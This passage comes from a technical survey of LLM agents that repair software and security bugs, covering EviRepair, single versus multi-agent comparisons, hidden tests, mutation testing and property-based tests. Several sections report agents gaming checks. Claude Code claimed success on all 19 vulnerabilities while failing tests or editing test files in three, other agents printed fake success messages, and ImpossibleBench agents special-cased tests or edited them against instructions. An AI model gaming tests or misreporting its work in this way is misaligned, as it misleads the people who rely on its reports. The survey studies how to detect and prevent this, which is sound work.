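The patching agents receive only this record from the diagnosis. A second coordinator converts it into a validation matrix, a table of cases with the outcome expected in each. For NodeBB, the program would have to reject "LOCKED" from an ordinary user and accept an unreserved tag. Other rows cover whether the patch applies cleanly and the project still builds. The matrix also includes claims that could not be confirmed during diagnosis, marked as unverified.

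The coordinator then points to the root cause and suggests two to four fixes, preferring the one that changes legitimate behaviour the least. A patching agent implements one fix, runs every case in the matrix and records the results.

The last agent, the patch reviewer, sees the record, the completed matrix and the code changes, but not the patching agent's reasoning. Every case in the matrix must have the expected outcome, and the reviewer must also find that the patch repairs the stated root cause. This second check is needed because the system wrote the matrix itself.

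Using a checklist, the reviewer rejects a patch that blocks only the demonstrated input or checks an input before the program converts it. The NodeBB patch made the second mistake. The coordinator sends a rejected patch back with the failed cases and the reasons, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer approves a patch or the budget runs out.

EviRepair is an example of strict binding. The patching agents cannot revise the diagnosis, so when a patch fails, they must revise the patch. If the consistency reviewer has accepted a false cause, the patching agents may keep changing a patch that can't work, or finish with one that satisfies a matrix based on the same mistake. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the recorded root cause was correct, or how often the patch reviewer rejected a patch for failing to address that cause.

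### EviRepair against single agents

Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. All three ran the same models in the same environment without network access, so they could not look up the real fixes.

The researchers used two benchmarks. PatchEval has 230 vulnerabilities in Go, Python and JavaScript programs, and the agent receives a description of each but no input that triggers it. SEC-bench has 300 tasks, and the agent also receives the output of a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. A task in either benchmark counts as resolved if the patch passes the hidden tests.

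| Benchmark | Model | Codex | OpenCode | EviRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.26% | 87.83% | 89.13% |
| PatchEval | GLM-5.2 | 67.39% | 60.87% | 73.04% |
| PatchEval | Qwen3.8-27B | 64.35% | 66.96% | 75.22% |
| PatchEval | Average | 70.00% | 71.89% | 79.13% |
| SEC-bench | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.00% | 90.00% | 96.33% |
| SEC-bench | GLM-5.2 | 62.00% | 77.33% | 94.00% |
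| SEC-bench | Qwen3.8-27B | 52.67% | 82.67% | 89.00% |
| SEC-bench | Average | 62.56% | 83.33% | 93.11% |

EviRepair came first with every model on both benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. With DeepSeek on PatchEval, it resolved only three more tasks than OpenCode, and OpenCode did better on the JavaScript tasks. The choice of single agent could matter more than switching from a single agent to EviRepair's team. On SEC-bench, OpenCode's average was almost 21 points above Codex's, about twice EviRepair's lead over OpenCode.

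On SEC-bench, EviRepair gained most on errors that typically crash a program far from the code at fault, which suggests that its diagnosis was useful. These were use-after-free errors, where a program uses memory it has already released, and null pointer errors, where it follows a pointer that was never set. The gain was smallest for heap buffer overflows, where the crash usually happens at the line that needs fixing.

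EviRepair's largest gains on PatchEval were on authorization flaws, whose fixes require deciding precisely which requests to allow. It had no advantage on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. Shi and colleagues suspect this was because the sandbox's blocked network kept the reproducer from observing such requests. EviRepair also resolved none of the PatchEval tasks whose reference patch changed four or more files, though there were very few of these. Its record assumes one root cause and one attack path.

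### The split or the extra work

EviRepair adds much more than a division between diagnosis and patching. Eight agents take part in each repair, even if the reviewers accept everything the first time. The agents must also write a reproduction script, list boundary cases and test the patch on all of them. A single agent could do these three tasks if its instructions required them.

To measure what each team contributes, Shi and colleagues replaced it with one agent. They did this on PatchEval, using only GLM-5.2.

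| Who diagnoses | Who patches | Tasks resolved (of 230) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | The same agent | 140 (60.87%) |
| One agent | A team | 159 (69.13%) |
| A team | One agent | 156 (67.83%) |
| A team | A team | 168 (73.04%) |

The two teams seem to catch some of the same mistakes. Compared with the single agent, the patching team alone adds 19 tasks and the diagnosis team alone adds 16, but together they add 28, less than the sum of 35. Shi and colleagues conclude instead that the teams reinforce each other, because removing both loses more tasks than the two separate removals combined. Their explanation, that one stage can catch an error the other missed, also fits this overlap.

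The table has no row for one diagnosing agent and one patching agent with only a written record between them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. The single agent in the first row is also a weak baseline. Its results match OpenCode's in all three languages, so it appears to be the ordinary OpenCode run rather than EviRepair without the division. Codex, using the same model and no division, resolved 155 tasks, only one fewer than EviRepair with a single patching agent.

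Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra agents add model calls, delay and expense, but they don't measure how much. EviRepair had up to three hours for diagnosis and two for patching, and the single agents had five hours in total, but a team working in parallel can do far more than one agent in the same time.

A fairer test would give each arrangement the same number of tokens. One agent would work alone through EviRepair's five fields and validation matrix, a pair would do the same work with a hand-off, and the full team would add its reviewers. If the single agent did as well as the pair, most of the benefit would come from the evidence, and developers could get that benefit with a longer prompt.

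### When one agent does as well

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents more directly, using 19 vulnerabilities in Java projects from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The systems received the source code, an input that crashed the program, the project's functional tests and the commit that introduced the flaw. A repair counted as successful if the program no longer crashed on that input and passed the functional tests.

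One agent in the team retrieves relevant code, and another writes a root-cause analysis that cites exact code and locations but doesn't propose an edit. A strategy agent turns this analysis into a plan, a patching agent writes the change, and a validation agent tests it. If the patch fails, a reflection agent decides which earlier stage should try again, so the diagnosis can still be revised. Most of the agents read and extend the same message history, so the patching agent sees much more than the diagnosis.

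Xu and colleagues also built a fixed pipeline and a single agent that chose its own actions. They ran all three systems with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Repairs with GPT-5 (of 19) | Repairs with Sonnet 4.5 (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Team of agents | 13 | 8 |
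| Claude Code | not tested | 16 |

The team repaired one more vulnerability than the single agent with GPT-5, but five fewer with Sonnet. The sample is too small for a difference of one to mean much. Claude Code repaired the most, although it had no separate diagnosing agent and no tools made for patching vulnerabilities.

The team also used more tokens than the single agent. On the ten vulnerabilities that both repaired with GPT-5, the team used about 1.3 million tokens and the single agent about 175,000. With Sonnet, the team used about 1.5 times as many as the single agent on the six that both repaired. Eight of the team's 13 repairs with GPT-5 needed only one pass through the agents, but the hardest took 60 agent calls.

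That hardest case was a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates distributed software. A loop that counted the colons in a server address restarted its search from the beginning each time, so it kept finding the same colon and never ended. The team fixed it by starting each search after the last colon found. Claude Code failed on this bug because it stopped before testing its patch against all the crashing inputs.

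Xu and colleagues present the case as evidence that specialized systems can complement a general agent. But the single agent and the fixed pipeline also repaired the bug with both models, so the case does not support splitting the work. With GPT-5, the single agent used 9,317 tokens and the team used 585,606.

Using separate agents may help more when the diagnosis is harder. Every system in this study received a crashing input and the commit that introduced the flaw, and the commit narrows the search considerably. On PatchEval, EviRepair's agents had neither and had to reconstruct the attack from a description.

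The study also shows why an agent's own report isn't enough to accept a patch. Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities, but when Xu and colleagues ran the full test suites, they found three cases where the patched program failed the functional tests or the agent had changed the test files.

### Whether the executing agent follows the plan

A written diagnosis can guide a repair only if the patching agent acts on it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents follow plans of any kind. On SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote a plan, which then went to an ordinary executor, an agent that chooses one action at a time. A program compared the executor's actions with the plan. It counted the plan as followed if the executor carried out the steps in order, even with other actions in between.

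Agents followed the plan in 25.4 percent of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 23.5 percent with Qwen3.6-35B and 12.1 percent with Gemma-4-26B. They usually did worse on longer plans. These figures are rough, because even people find it hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. Two annotators who judged 100 runs from a benchmark of simulated household tasks agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

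Oota and colleagues then enforced the plans with ordinary program code. In one version, the agent had to carry out a fixed plan step by step. In another, it could revise the remaining steps after each result. In a third, an orchestrator divided the task into subgoals, gave each to a worker and combined the results. The table shows the share of issues whose patches passed the hidden tests.

| Model | No plan | Plan given as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised after each step | Subgoals given to workers |
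|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% |

Dividing the task among workers gave the best result with all three models, though the strongest model gained the least. Giving the plan as text helped only Qwen. The orchestrator also makes its own model calls, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

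The two middle columns offer some evidence on whether a patching agent should be allowed to revise the record. DeepSeek did slightly better when it could revise its plan, but Qwen and Gemma did clearly better when they had to follow the original. A weaker model may lose track of the task when it replans, while a stronger one can correct a mistake. These results apply only indirectly to diagnoses, because the plans listed steps and didn't have to name a cause. Oota and colleagues did not check whether the patches repaired the root cause.

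A plan supplied as text can still help a strong agent if it suits the task. In *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted plans from earlier repairs to each new issue and raised mini-SWE-agent's resolution rate from 75.8 to 81.0 percent.

Another model's rating of a plan may not predict whether the plan will work. On the household tasks, a judge model's ratings were barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). A reviewer that only reads a diagnosis could be similarly uninformative, so there is reason to have it rerun the evidence, as EviRepair's consistency reviewer does.

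### Keeping the diagnosis in view until the edit

An agent can also lose a correct diagnosis without handing it to another agent. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives an example from Django. When a program calls `flush()`, waiting output should appear immediately. Django's `OutputWrapper` class passes most calls to the real output stream, but it inherits a `flush()` that does nothing. Progress messages from the `migrate` command therefore stayed hidden until the command finished.

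An ordinary mini-SWE-agent found this cause but later decided that it could not modify Django's core classes and edited `migrate.py`, which doesn't contain the fault. It failed in all three runs. PMCoder, which Zhang and colleagues built on the same agent, also found the cause and then accidentally damaged the correct file. It restored the file, retrieved its earlier diagnosis from memory and added a working `flush()` to `OutputWrapper`. It solved the issue in two of three runs.

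PMCoder uses one agent to diagnose and patch, but separate program code handles the record-keeping. A planner divides the repair into exploration, hypothesis, implementation and verification phases, and a memory stores what the agent has read and tried. PMCoder selects memories based on the current phase and adds them to the agent's next tool output. The memory also reports repeated failures to the planner. For example, if the agent keeps editing the same file without success, the planner can suggest restoring the file and starting again.

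The planner also needs a way to check whether the repair worked, because the agent's own claims are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues examined a small sample of runs that ended with a claim of success. Some agents had only printed a success message, and others had tests that could not fail.

PMCoder therefore uses a reproduction script where it can. Before the repair starts, the same model writes a script from the issue text, and PMCoder keeps it only if it reproduces the failure on the original code. PMCoder reruns the script after edits, up to four times per issue. The planner doesn't mark verification as complete while the latest run still shows the bug. But the agent can still submit the patch, because this rule only controls the planner's record of progress.

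Zhang and colleagues ran the agent three times on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B, with and without each main part.

| Version | Average issues resolved (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 142.3 (28.5%) |
| Planner only | 148.7 (29.7%) |
| Memory only | 150.7 (30.1%) |
| Planner and memory | 167.3 (33.5%) |

The two parts together added 25 resolved issues, more than the sum of their separate gains. This fits the Django case, where the agent needed to recall its diagnosis when it returned to editing. PMCoder also improved results with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the gains were smaller and came from one run each. Almost all the gain with Qwen came on issues that annotators had estimated would take a person under an hour. In the run that Zhang and colleagues broke down by difficulty, PMCoder resolved two of the 45 issues with longer estimates, and the ordinary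 agent resolved none.

In the same comparison, PMCoder had a usable reproduction script for 185 issues. It raised the number resolved from 45 to 64 on these, a gain of 10.3 percentage points, and from 94 to 106 on the other 315, a gain of 3.8 points. The scripts probably account for part of the difference, but PMCoder may also work better on bugs that are easy to reproduce.

A passing script is better evidence than the agent's claim that it fixed the bug, but a patch that fixes only the symptom can also make the script pass. In a small sample, the script passed for 18 of the 20 patches that resolved the issue and for 5 of the 18 that failed the hidden tests. About one pass in five therefore came from a patch that did not resolve the issue.

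## Hidden tests and tests checked against deliberately wrong patches

An agent that writes both the patch and the test can get both wrong in the same way. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may repair the function for ordinary lists and then test it with an ordinary list, so the patch passes even though the bug remains.

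Developers can reduce the chance that a patch will pass a test by accident. They can hide the test from the patching agent, change its inputs or expected values, run it with and without the patch, or check that it rejects deliberately wrong patches.

### When the patch and the test share a mistake

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's patch and test are both wrong. OpenHands, running GPT-5 mini, wrote a patch and a reproduction test for each of 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patch failed the hidden tests on 38.3 percent of the issues. The test was wrong on 27.7 percent, meaning that it passed on the old code or failed on the developers' fix. If these errors were independent, both would occur on 10.6 percent of the issues (0.383 × 0.277), but both occurred on 19.9 percent. Part of the gap may come from difficulty, since an obscure issue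 makes both the patch and the test harder to write.

Valid tests can also pass on wrong patches. On 80 of the 166 issues that the agent failed to resolve, its test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. But the test also passed on the agent's wrong patch, so the agent stopped.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied test overfitting using patches from Agentless and tests from a separate generator, e-Otter++. Both systems ran the same model on 449 issues. A patch overfits if it passes the generated test but fails the benchmark's tests.

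| Model | Patches that passed the generated test | Overfitted patches among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The revision step showed the model a failing test and let it change the patch or the test, up to 15 times. With Claude, 22 more patches passed their tests after revision, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had already been correct, and revision broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five resolved issues. Both models are old, so current rates may be lower. But separate systems wrote the patches and the tests, so separating the two jobs doesn't prevent overfitting.

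The revised patch for the issue django-12308 is an example of overfitting. Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON with Python's punctuation, and the generated test checked one small dictionary. The patch passed that test by converting values to JSON text, but it showed the placeholder for an empty field whenever the conversion failed. One of the hidden tests uses a value that can't be converted and requires its contents to appear anyway. The patch overfitted because it handled this case badly, but it wasn't a symptom patch, since it changed the function responsible for the bug.

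According to Tan and colleagues, a 2026 project called SWE-ABS used adversarial analysis to show that weak tests in the benchmark had inflated success rates. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, tests that demand more than the issue specifies.

### Which tests help an agent

The SymPy issue sympy-21612 shows why a valid test may not distinguish a repair from a symptom patch. SymPy's printer left out the brackets around denominators of the form 1/X, which changed the meaning of the formula. The developers fixed this by widening a type check that didn't recognize such denominators. A symptom patch could instead simplify the formula before printing, so that no such denominator reached the check. Tan and colleagues compare three tests, all of which fail on the old code.

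| Kind of test | What it checks | Developers' fix | Symptom patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | The exact printed text of two formulas | Passes | Fails |
| Lax | The text differs from the faulty text in the issue | Passes | Passes |
| Misaligned | The exact text of the simplified formula | Fails | Passes |

To sort generated tests into these groups, the researchers had a model write plausible but wrong versions of each of the developers' fixes. They then calculated the share of these versions that passed the generated test but failed the developers' tests. They called a valid test lax if this share was at or above the median, about 20 percent. Then they gave each test to a repair agent.

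| Kind of test | Pairs of issue and test | Resolved without the test | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Half of the valid tests therefore didn't help, and the misaligned ones did harm. An agent working on a new bug can't sort its tests this way, because the method requires the developers' fix.

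*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that better test generators did not lead to better patches. Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 resolved 74 of 100 issues when it wrote its own tests, and 71, 71 and 73 when it was instead given tests from each of three specialized generators in turn.

One reason was that a single test often covered only part of the issue. In django-13512, Django's admin displayed Chinese text as escape codes both in an editable form and on a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and left the read-only page broken.

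SWE-Doctor, the system Guo and colleagues built in response, lists every behaviour the issue requires and writes a test for each. It runs the tests under a debugger and records the suspected location, the symptom, the path between them and the values it observed. The patching agent receives these records as evidence and must check that its patch covers all the requirements before submitting it.

Across five models, SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 75.7 percent of the Python bug-fixing issues in SWE-bench Verified and 59.4 percent of those in SWE-bench Pro. On Pro, it resolved 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more than two simpler agents did. The runtime records helped mainly on issues where the generated test was wrong and would have rejected the developers' fix. An agent can evidently learn from what the program did during a test even if the test expects the wrong result. Smytzek and colleagues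 built their cause chains from the developers' tests, but SWE-Doctor's results suggest that generated tests can also support a useful diagnosis.

### Hiding the test from the patching agent

ExecCritic, Tao and colleagues' system, uses one agent to write the test and another to write the patch. The test agent sees only the issue and the unrepaired code. It submits a test, the command that runs it and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. Ordinary program code runs the test and keeps it only if it fails cleanly on the unrepaired code. The test agent gets five tries, after which neither agent can change the test.

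The repair agent never sees the test's source. It writes a patch, and the framework applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project, runs the test and returns part of the output. If the test fails, the agent can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if it thinks the test is wrong. If the test passes, the framework submits the patch at once.

In django-14765, a function had to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The agent's first patch checked the type only when the argument wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The hidden test checked that an empty list raised an error. The agent recognized the gap from the output and extended the check to every value except None.

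Tao and colleagues then varied the test writer while keeping the same repair agent, an untrained Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. The middle column gives the share of issues for which the writer produced a test that fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix.

| Who wrote the test | Valid tests | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
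| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The developers | – | 69.4% |

Weak tests lowered the resolution rate even though the patching agent couldn't see or edit them, probably because the agent changed good patches to satisfy wrong expectations. After separate training for both roles, the pair's resolution rate was 72.6 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for the trained patching agent without any test. The test therefore added 4.3 points but required extra computation.

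With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the test raised the rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5 to 85.7 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, the rate rose only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, although feedback from the developers' tests raised it to 73.4 percent. Tao and colleagues suspect that one test, focused on one behaviour, covers too little of these larger tasks. The median task has three fail-to-pass tests on Pro and one on Verified.

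These comparisons show that a good test is valuable, but they don't isolate the effect of hiding it. Ahmed and colleagues hid the test in their revision step with Claude, telling the model only whether its patch had passed. With the test hidden, 18 patches passed after revision and 13 of those were overfitted, compared with 22 and 14 when the model could see the test. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that hiding a test makes a passing patch more trustworthy. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that their two agents can still misread an issue in the same way.

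### Changing the inputs or the expected values

Hiding a test helps more against an agent that deliberately games it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour by giving agents tests that no honest solution can pass. For example, a test might require a function that identifies prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass this test by adding a special case for 7.

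The researchers altered tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, by either changing one expected value or adding a check that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, they discarded altered tests that the developers' fix or an empty patch could pass. They instructed the agents to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass counts as cheating.

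GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54 percent of those with contradictory checks. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote special cases, made a comparison return true for any value, or counted function calls to give different answers to the same input. All the models tested date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

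Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read the tests but not edit them restored their normal performance, though they could still write special cases for the tests. Allowing the agent to stop and report a faulty task reduced GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

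An impossible test measures an agent's tendency to cheat, but it can't be used to accept a repair, because a correct patch must fail it. To check a real patch for special cases, a developer has to change the input and supply the correct result for the new input. For example, if an agent repairs the date reader only for the date in the issue, 29 February 2024, a test with 29 February 2028 would fail.

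But a page that skips every empty date will pass for both 2024 and 2028 if the test checks only for a crash. New inputs of the same kind can catch a patch written for one example, but not a patch that hides the symptom for all of them.

### Running the test with the patch and without it

Mohsin and colleagues tested location bans that depend on running the agent's reproduction script twice, once with the patch and once on a copy with the patch reverted. A larger search tries up to eight combinations of a location and a repair approach, and scores each patch. The same check determines how far to trust a patch and when to stop the search.

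| Script with the patch | Script without the patch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails, and two further checks succeed | 1.2 |
| Passes | Fails, but a further check does not succeed | 1.0 |
| Passes | Gives no verdict | 0.3 |
| Passes | Passes | 0, and the search drops the location |
| Gives no usable result | – | 0 |

The further checks are whether the project's existing tests still pass and whether the script runs the lines the patch changed. A score of at least 1.0 can end the search. A patch that breaks an existing test can still reach that score, because the scoring treats the test as one that was already failing.

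This search resolved 264 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (52.8 percent), compared with 234 (46.8 percent) for eight ordinary attempts, and took less than half as many steps. Mohsin and colleagues then removed parts of the search.

| Version of the search | Issues resolved | Steps per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 264 | 503 |
| No early stopping | 264 | 728 |
| No check of existing tests or changed lines | 261 | 511 |
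| Four combinations instead of eight | 246 | 452 |
| Script run only with the patch | 237 | 665 |

Without the reverted copy, the search resolved 47.4 percent of the issues, only three more issues than the eight ordinary attempts did. Some of this loss comes from the location bans, which can't work without the reverted copy. The search also stopped early on 118 issues instead of 102, so it accepted more patches on weaker evidence.

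A symptom patch can still pass this check. If the script only prints the page for 29 February, a patch that skips empty dates gets the top score of 1.2, as long as the existing tests pass.

### Making the test reject wrong versions of the patch

In mutation testing, developers put small faults into a working program to see whether its tests fail. They can check a bug fix's test the same way, by putting a fault into the patch. For Matplotlib's DPI bug, a mutant of the correct patch might halve the DPI before saving, instead of restoring the original value. A test at a pixel ratio of 2 would still pass with this mutant. Matplotlib's own test uses a ratio of 7 and would fail, because the mutant would halve 294 to 147 and the correct value is 42.

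Mohsin and colleagues work through an example from matplotlib-21568. The agent's patch changed eleven lines in one file, and the test ran all of them. A model then wrote eight mutants of the patch, covering five kinds of fault. The right-hand column shows a wrong repair of the date reader for each kind.

| Kind of fault | Mutants of the Matplotlib patch | A similar fault in the date reader |
|---|---|---|
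| Boundary | 2 | Treats 1900 as a leap year |
| Value | 2 | Returns 28 February |
| Control flow | 2 | Returns before reaching the leap-day code |
| Logic | 1 | Accepts 29 February only in ordinary years |
| Effect | 1 | Works out the date but does not store it |

The test rejected all eight mutants through failed assertions. A crash would not have counted as a rejection, because a mutant can crash without the test checking anything useful. According to Mohsin and colleagues, a test that checked only whether the reported input still caused an error would have caught at most one mutant.

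Eight rejected mutants are still weak evidence. Suppose that a share ρ of all possible mutants would pass the test. The chance that the test rejects M mutants drawn at random is then (1 − ρ)^M. The largest ρ for which this chance is still at least 5 percent is

ρ = 1 − 0.05^(1/M)

If the tests catch all eight mutants, up to 31 percent of all possible mutants might still survive, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31). This upper limit falls slowly as the tests catch more mutants without missing any.

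| Mutants tested, all rejected | Upper limit on the share that would survive |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The formula assumes that the test is fixed and that each mutant is an independent draw. In the Matplotlib example, the agent could revise its test until no mutant survived, and the model generated the mutants to cover several kinds of fault. The true survival rate could therefore be above 31 percent.

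A sound estimate requires fresh mutants, made after the test is final. Mohsin and colleagues used such mutants to evaluate agents they had trained to write tests. When the training mutants came only from fixed rules, the agents' tests rejected every mutant on all the training issues, but only 66 percent of fresh mutants on new issues. When a strong model also wrote training mutants, the tests rejected every mutant on 88 percent of the training issues, and 85 percent of fresh mutants on new issues.

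Mutants can also be easier to reject than agents' real mistakes. The trained agent's tests rejected 91 percent of mutants of familiar kinds, but only 74 percent of wrong patches other systems had produced while trying to fix the bug. They also rejected 22 percent of correct alternative patches, which is a risk of making tests stricter.

### Strengthening the test during the repair

CoHarden, the system from *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, uses mutants while the agent is still fixing the bug. The agent first writes a test for the visible failure and may not edit the source. It then writes a patch and revises the test. In each round, a model produces up to 12 mutants of the current patch. Some suppress the symptom, and others repair only part of the bug, add special cases for certain inputs or replace the intended behaviour with different behaviour.

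CoHarden runs the mutants against both the new test and the one from the previous round. If the new test accepts more than a fifth of the mutants that the old one rejected, counted as a share of all mutants (three out of 12, for example), the agent receives feedback from the surviving mutants and tries again, for up to five rounds.

This rule limits how much weaker a test can become, but it doesn't require the test to reject every mutant. CoHarden can stop even when a mutant passes both tests.

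Tan and colleagues ran CoHarden with GPT-5 mini on the same 433 issues and removed each phase in turn.

| Version | Issues resolved | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without strengthening the test | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Almost all the gain required both phases. Writing the test first produced more valid tests, but the patches did not improve until CoHarden also strengthened those tests. Strengthening lowered the share of valid tests from 83.3 percent at the start to 78.9 percent at the end, apparently because some became too strict to accept the developers' fix. An agent that revised its work for the same number of rounds without this method resolved 63.8 percent, which suggests that extra effort explains only a small part of the improvement. With Claude Opus 4.5, CoHarden resolved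 78.7 percent, four points more than the best competing system.

During a repair, however, CoHarden can only make mutants by altering its current patch, which may itself be wrong. If that patch makes the page skip empty dates, one mutant might skip too many dates and another might print a blank line. A test could reject every mutant and still accept the symptom patch they came from. CoHarden hardly improves after the third round, and Tan and colleagues suggest a similar reason, which is that the test and the patch adapt to each other.

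### When a test can tell the cause from the symptom

All four devices check a patch by its behaviour. They can show that it repairs the cause only if the test includes an input on which a repair of the cause and a symptom patch give different results. The date bug in the table shows why the choice of input matters. One symptom patch makes the page skip empty dates, and another makes the page work out the correct date itself.

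| Test | Date reader repaired | Date reader returns 28 February | Page skips empty dates | Page works out the date itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing 29 February does not crash | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The page shows 29 February | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The exported file contains 29 February | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The date reader returns 29 February | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

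The crash test would still accept all three wrong patches if it were hidden or run both with and without each patch. A test that checks the printed date is stricter, but it still accepts the patch that makes the page work out the date itself. The export test rejects that patch because the exporter gets its date from the same faulty function without going through the page.

A test writer who has only the issue will probably test the page, where the user saw the crash. A correct diagnosis gives a reason to test the exporter, because it places the fault in the date reader, a function that both features use. If only the page used the date reader, a test would have to call that function directly to distinguish the last patch from a repair of the cause.

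## Property-based and invariant tests derived from the diagnosis

A diagnosis usually covers many inputs, while an ordinary test checks only one. If an agent finds that the date reader returns nothing for 29 February, the claim applies to every leap year and to every feature that reads dates. A property-based test can check a claim this broad. It consists of a general rule, called a property, which a library such as Hypothesis for Python checks on many generated inputs.

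Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express this as a formula. A program f turns an input x from a set X into an output f(x), and the test checks samples of the claim

for every x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property. The test needs a generator, which draws valid inputs, and an oracle, which checks whether the output satisfies the property. When Hypothesis finds an input that violates the property, it searches for a simpler one that also violates it and reports that one.

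### From a cause to a rule

An agent can turn its diagnosis into a property-based test in four steps.

1. It restates the cause as a rule that the fault breaks. For the date bug, the rule could be that the date reader returns the same day, month and year that the text contains.
2. It writes a generator that reaches the conditions named in the diagnosis, in this case one that often draws 29 February.
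3. It runs the test on the unrepaired code and confirms that the rule fails. If the rule holds, either the diagnosis is wrong or the generator never reaches the fault.
4. It writes the patch, and the framework accepts the patch only if the rule now holds.

The order matters because an agent that writes the rule after the patch can choose one that the patch already satisfies.

The rule also has to be strong enough to reject wrong patches. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses half the list can still pass, so the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input. A rule that the date reader always returns some date would be too weak in the same way, because a patch that returns 28 February would satisfy it.

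The study sorts oracles into families, which also suggest ways to phrase a diagnosis as a rule.

| Kind of oracle | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | One result against a stated condition | The date reader returns the day, month and year in the text |
| Differential | The result against an independent implementation | The date reader agrees with Python's own date library |
| Metamorphic | Two results whose inputs differ in a known way | A figure saved on an ordinary screen and the same figure saved on a high-density one reload with the same DPI |
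| Algebraic | An operation followed by its inverse | Saving and reloading a figure returns its original DPI |

The metamorphic rule is useful when the agent doesn't know the correct value (here, 100 DPI), because the agent only needs to know that the screen should not affect the saved figure. The rule is too weak on its own, since a patch that saved every figure at 72 DPI would satisfy it.

### A rule for Matplotlib's DPI bug

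The following test for matplotlib-23476 is an illustration, not part of Matplotlib or of any experiment. It turns the diagnosis "the save routine stores a screen-specific DPI" into the rule that saving and reloading must preserve the DPI for any starting value, screen ratio and number of repeats.

```python
@given(dpi=st.integers(50, 400),
       ratio=st.integers(1, 4),
       repeats=st.integers(1, 5))
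def test_saving_preserves_dpi(dpi, ratio, repeats):
    figure = Figure(dpi=dpi)
    for _ in range(repeats):
        figure.canvas._set_device_pixel_ratio(ratio)
        figure = pickle.loads(pickle.dumps(figure))
        assert figure.dpi == dpi
```

The first three lines are the generator, and the last line is the oracle. Each pass through the loop shows the figure on a screen with the given ratio, saves it, reloads it and checks the DPI before any screen can change it again.

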